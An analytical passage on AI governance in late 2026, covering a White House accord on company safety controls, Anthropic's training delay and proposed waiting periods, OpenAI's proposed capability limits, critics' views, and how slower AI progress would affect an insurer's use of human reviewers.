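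On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls within each company, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

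If the companies keep their word, outside auditors could make it harder for any of them to cut corners unnoticed. All four layers concern how companies control their own models, so they are relevant to loss of control, but they give an insurer or a patent office no new reason to keep people involved in the work.

Developments since October have been more substantial. On 30 November, a few weeks after METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

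This is better evidence of restraint than the earlier pauses, because Anthropic was not responding to an emergency and had just become a public company with shareholders to satisfy. It is still limited, since smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve AI capabilities. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a laboratory used to produce a new model every eight months, and AI has cut this to four. A 14-day wait would offset at most about 12% of the time saved, and a 90-day wait at most about 75%. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

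The waiting period comes closer than any other proposal of 2026 to a rule in favour of augmentation. Amodei says it is meant to keep people in the loop of AI development. It applies to the one field where AI that assists people may be leaving everyone else with less time. It gives existing researchers time to study a model before that model starts work on the next one, though it does not require anyone to employ more researchers.

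In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to turn these steps into law. His outline also includes risk assessments before training, independent tests, and embedded evaluators. According to UA.News, a regulator could block the release of a dangerous model, and companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without suitable safeguards. A law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of taking these steps, because it would also bind Anthropic's American rivals.

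Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favours keeping export controls on China and welcomes the hotline the two governments have agreed on for reporting AI incidents. Zvi thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take more precautions than Amodei proposes.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies could raise in stages as they showed that their safeguards work. It wants the whole industry to share these standards so that cautious companies do not lose out. UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Another problem is that laboratories calculate the proposed measure of capability in different ways.

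Existing promises have proved hard to keep in full. Zvi writes that companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that set out to satisfy only the letter of the law. Others think Anthropic wants regulation to burden its competitors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, by contrast, thinks a slowdown doesn't go far enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

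Slower progress in AI would lead an insurer to keep its human reviewer for longer, even though none of these proposals would regulate whom it employs. If the agent's error rate halved every two years instead of every year, the company would keep her for about 14 months instead of seven. If the company also bore full liability, it would keep her for just over five years.
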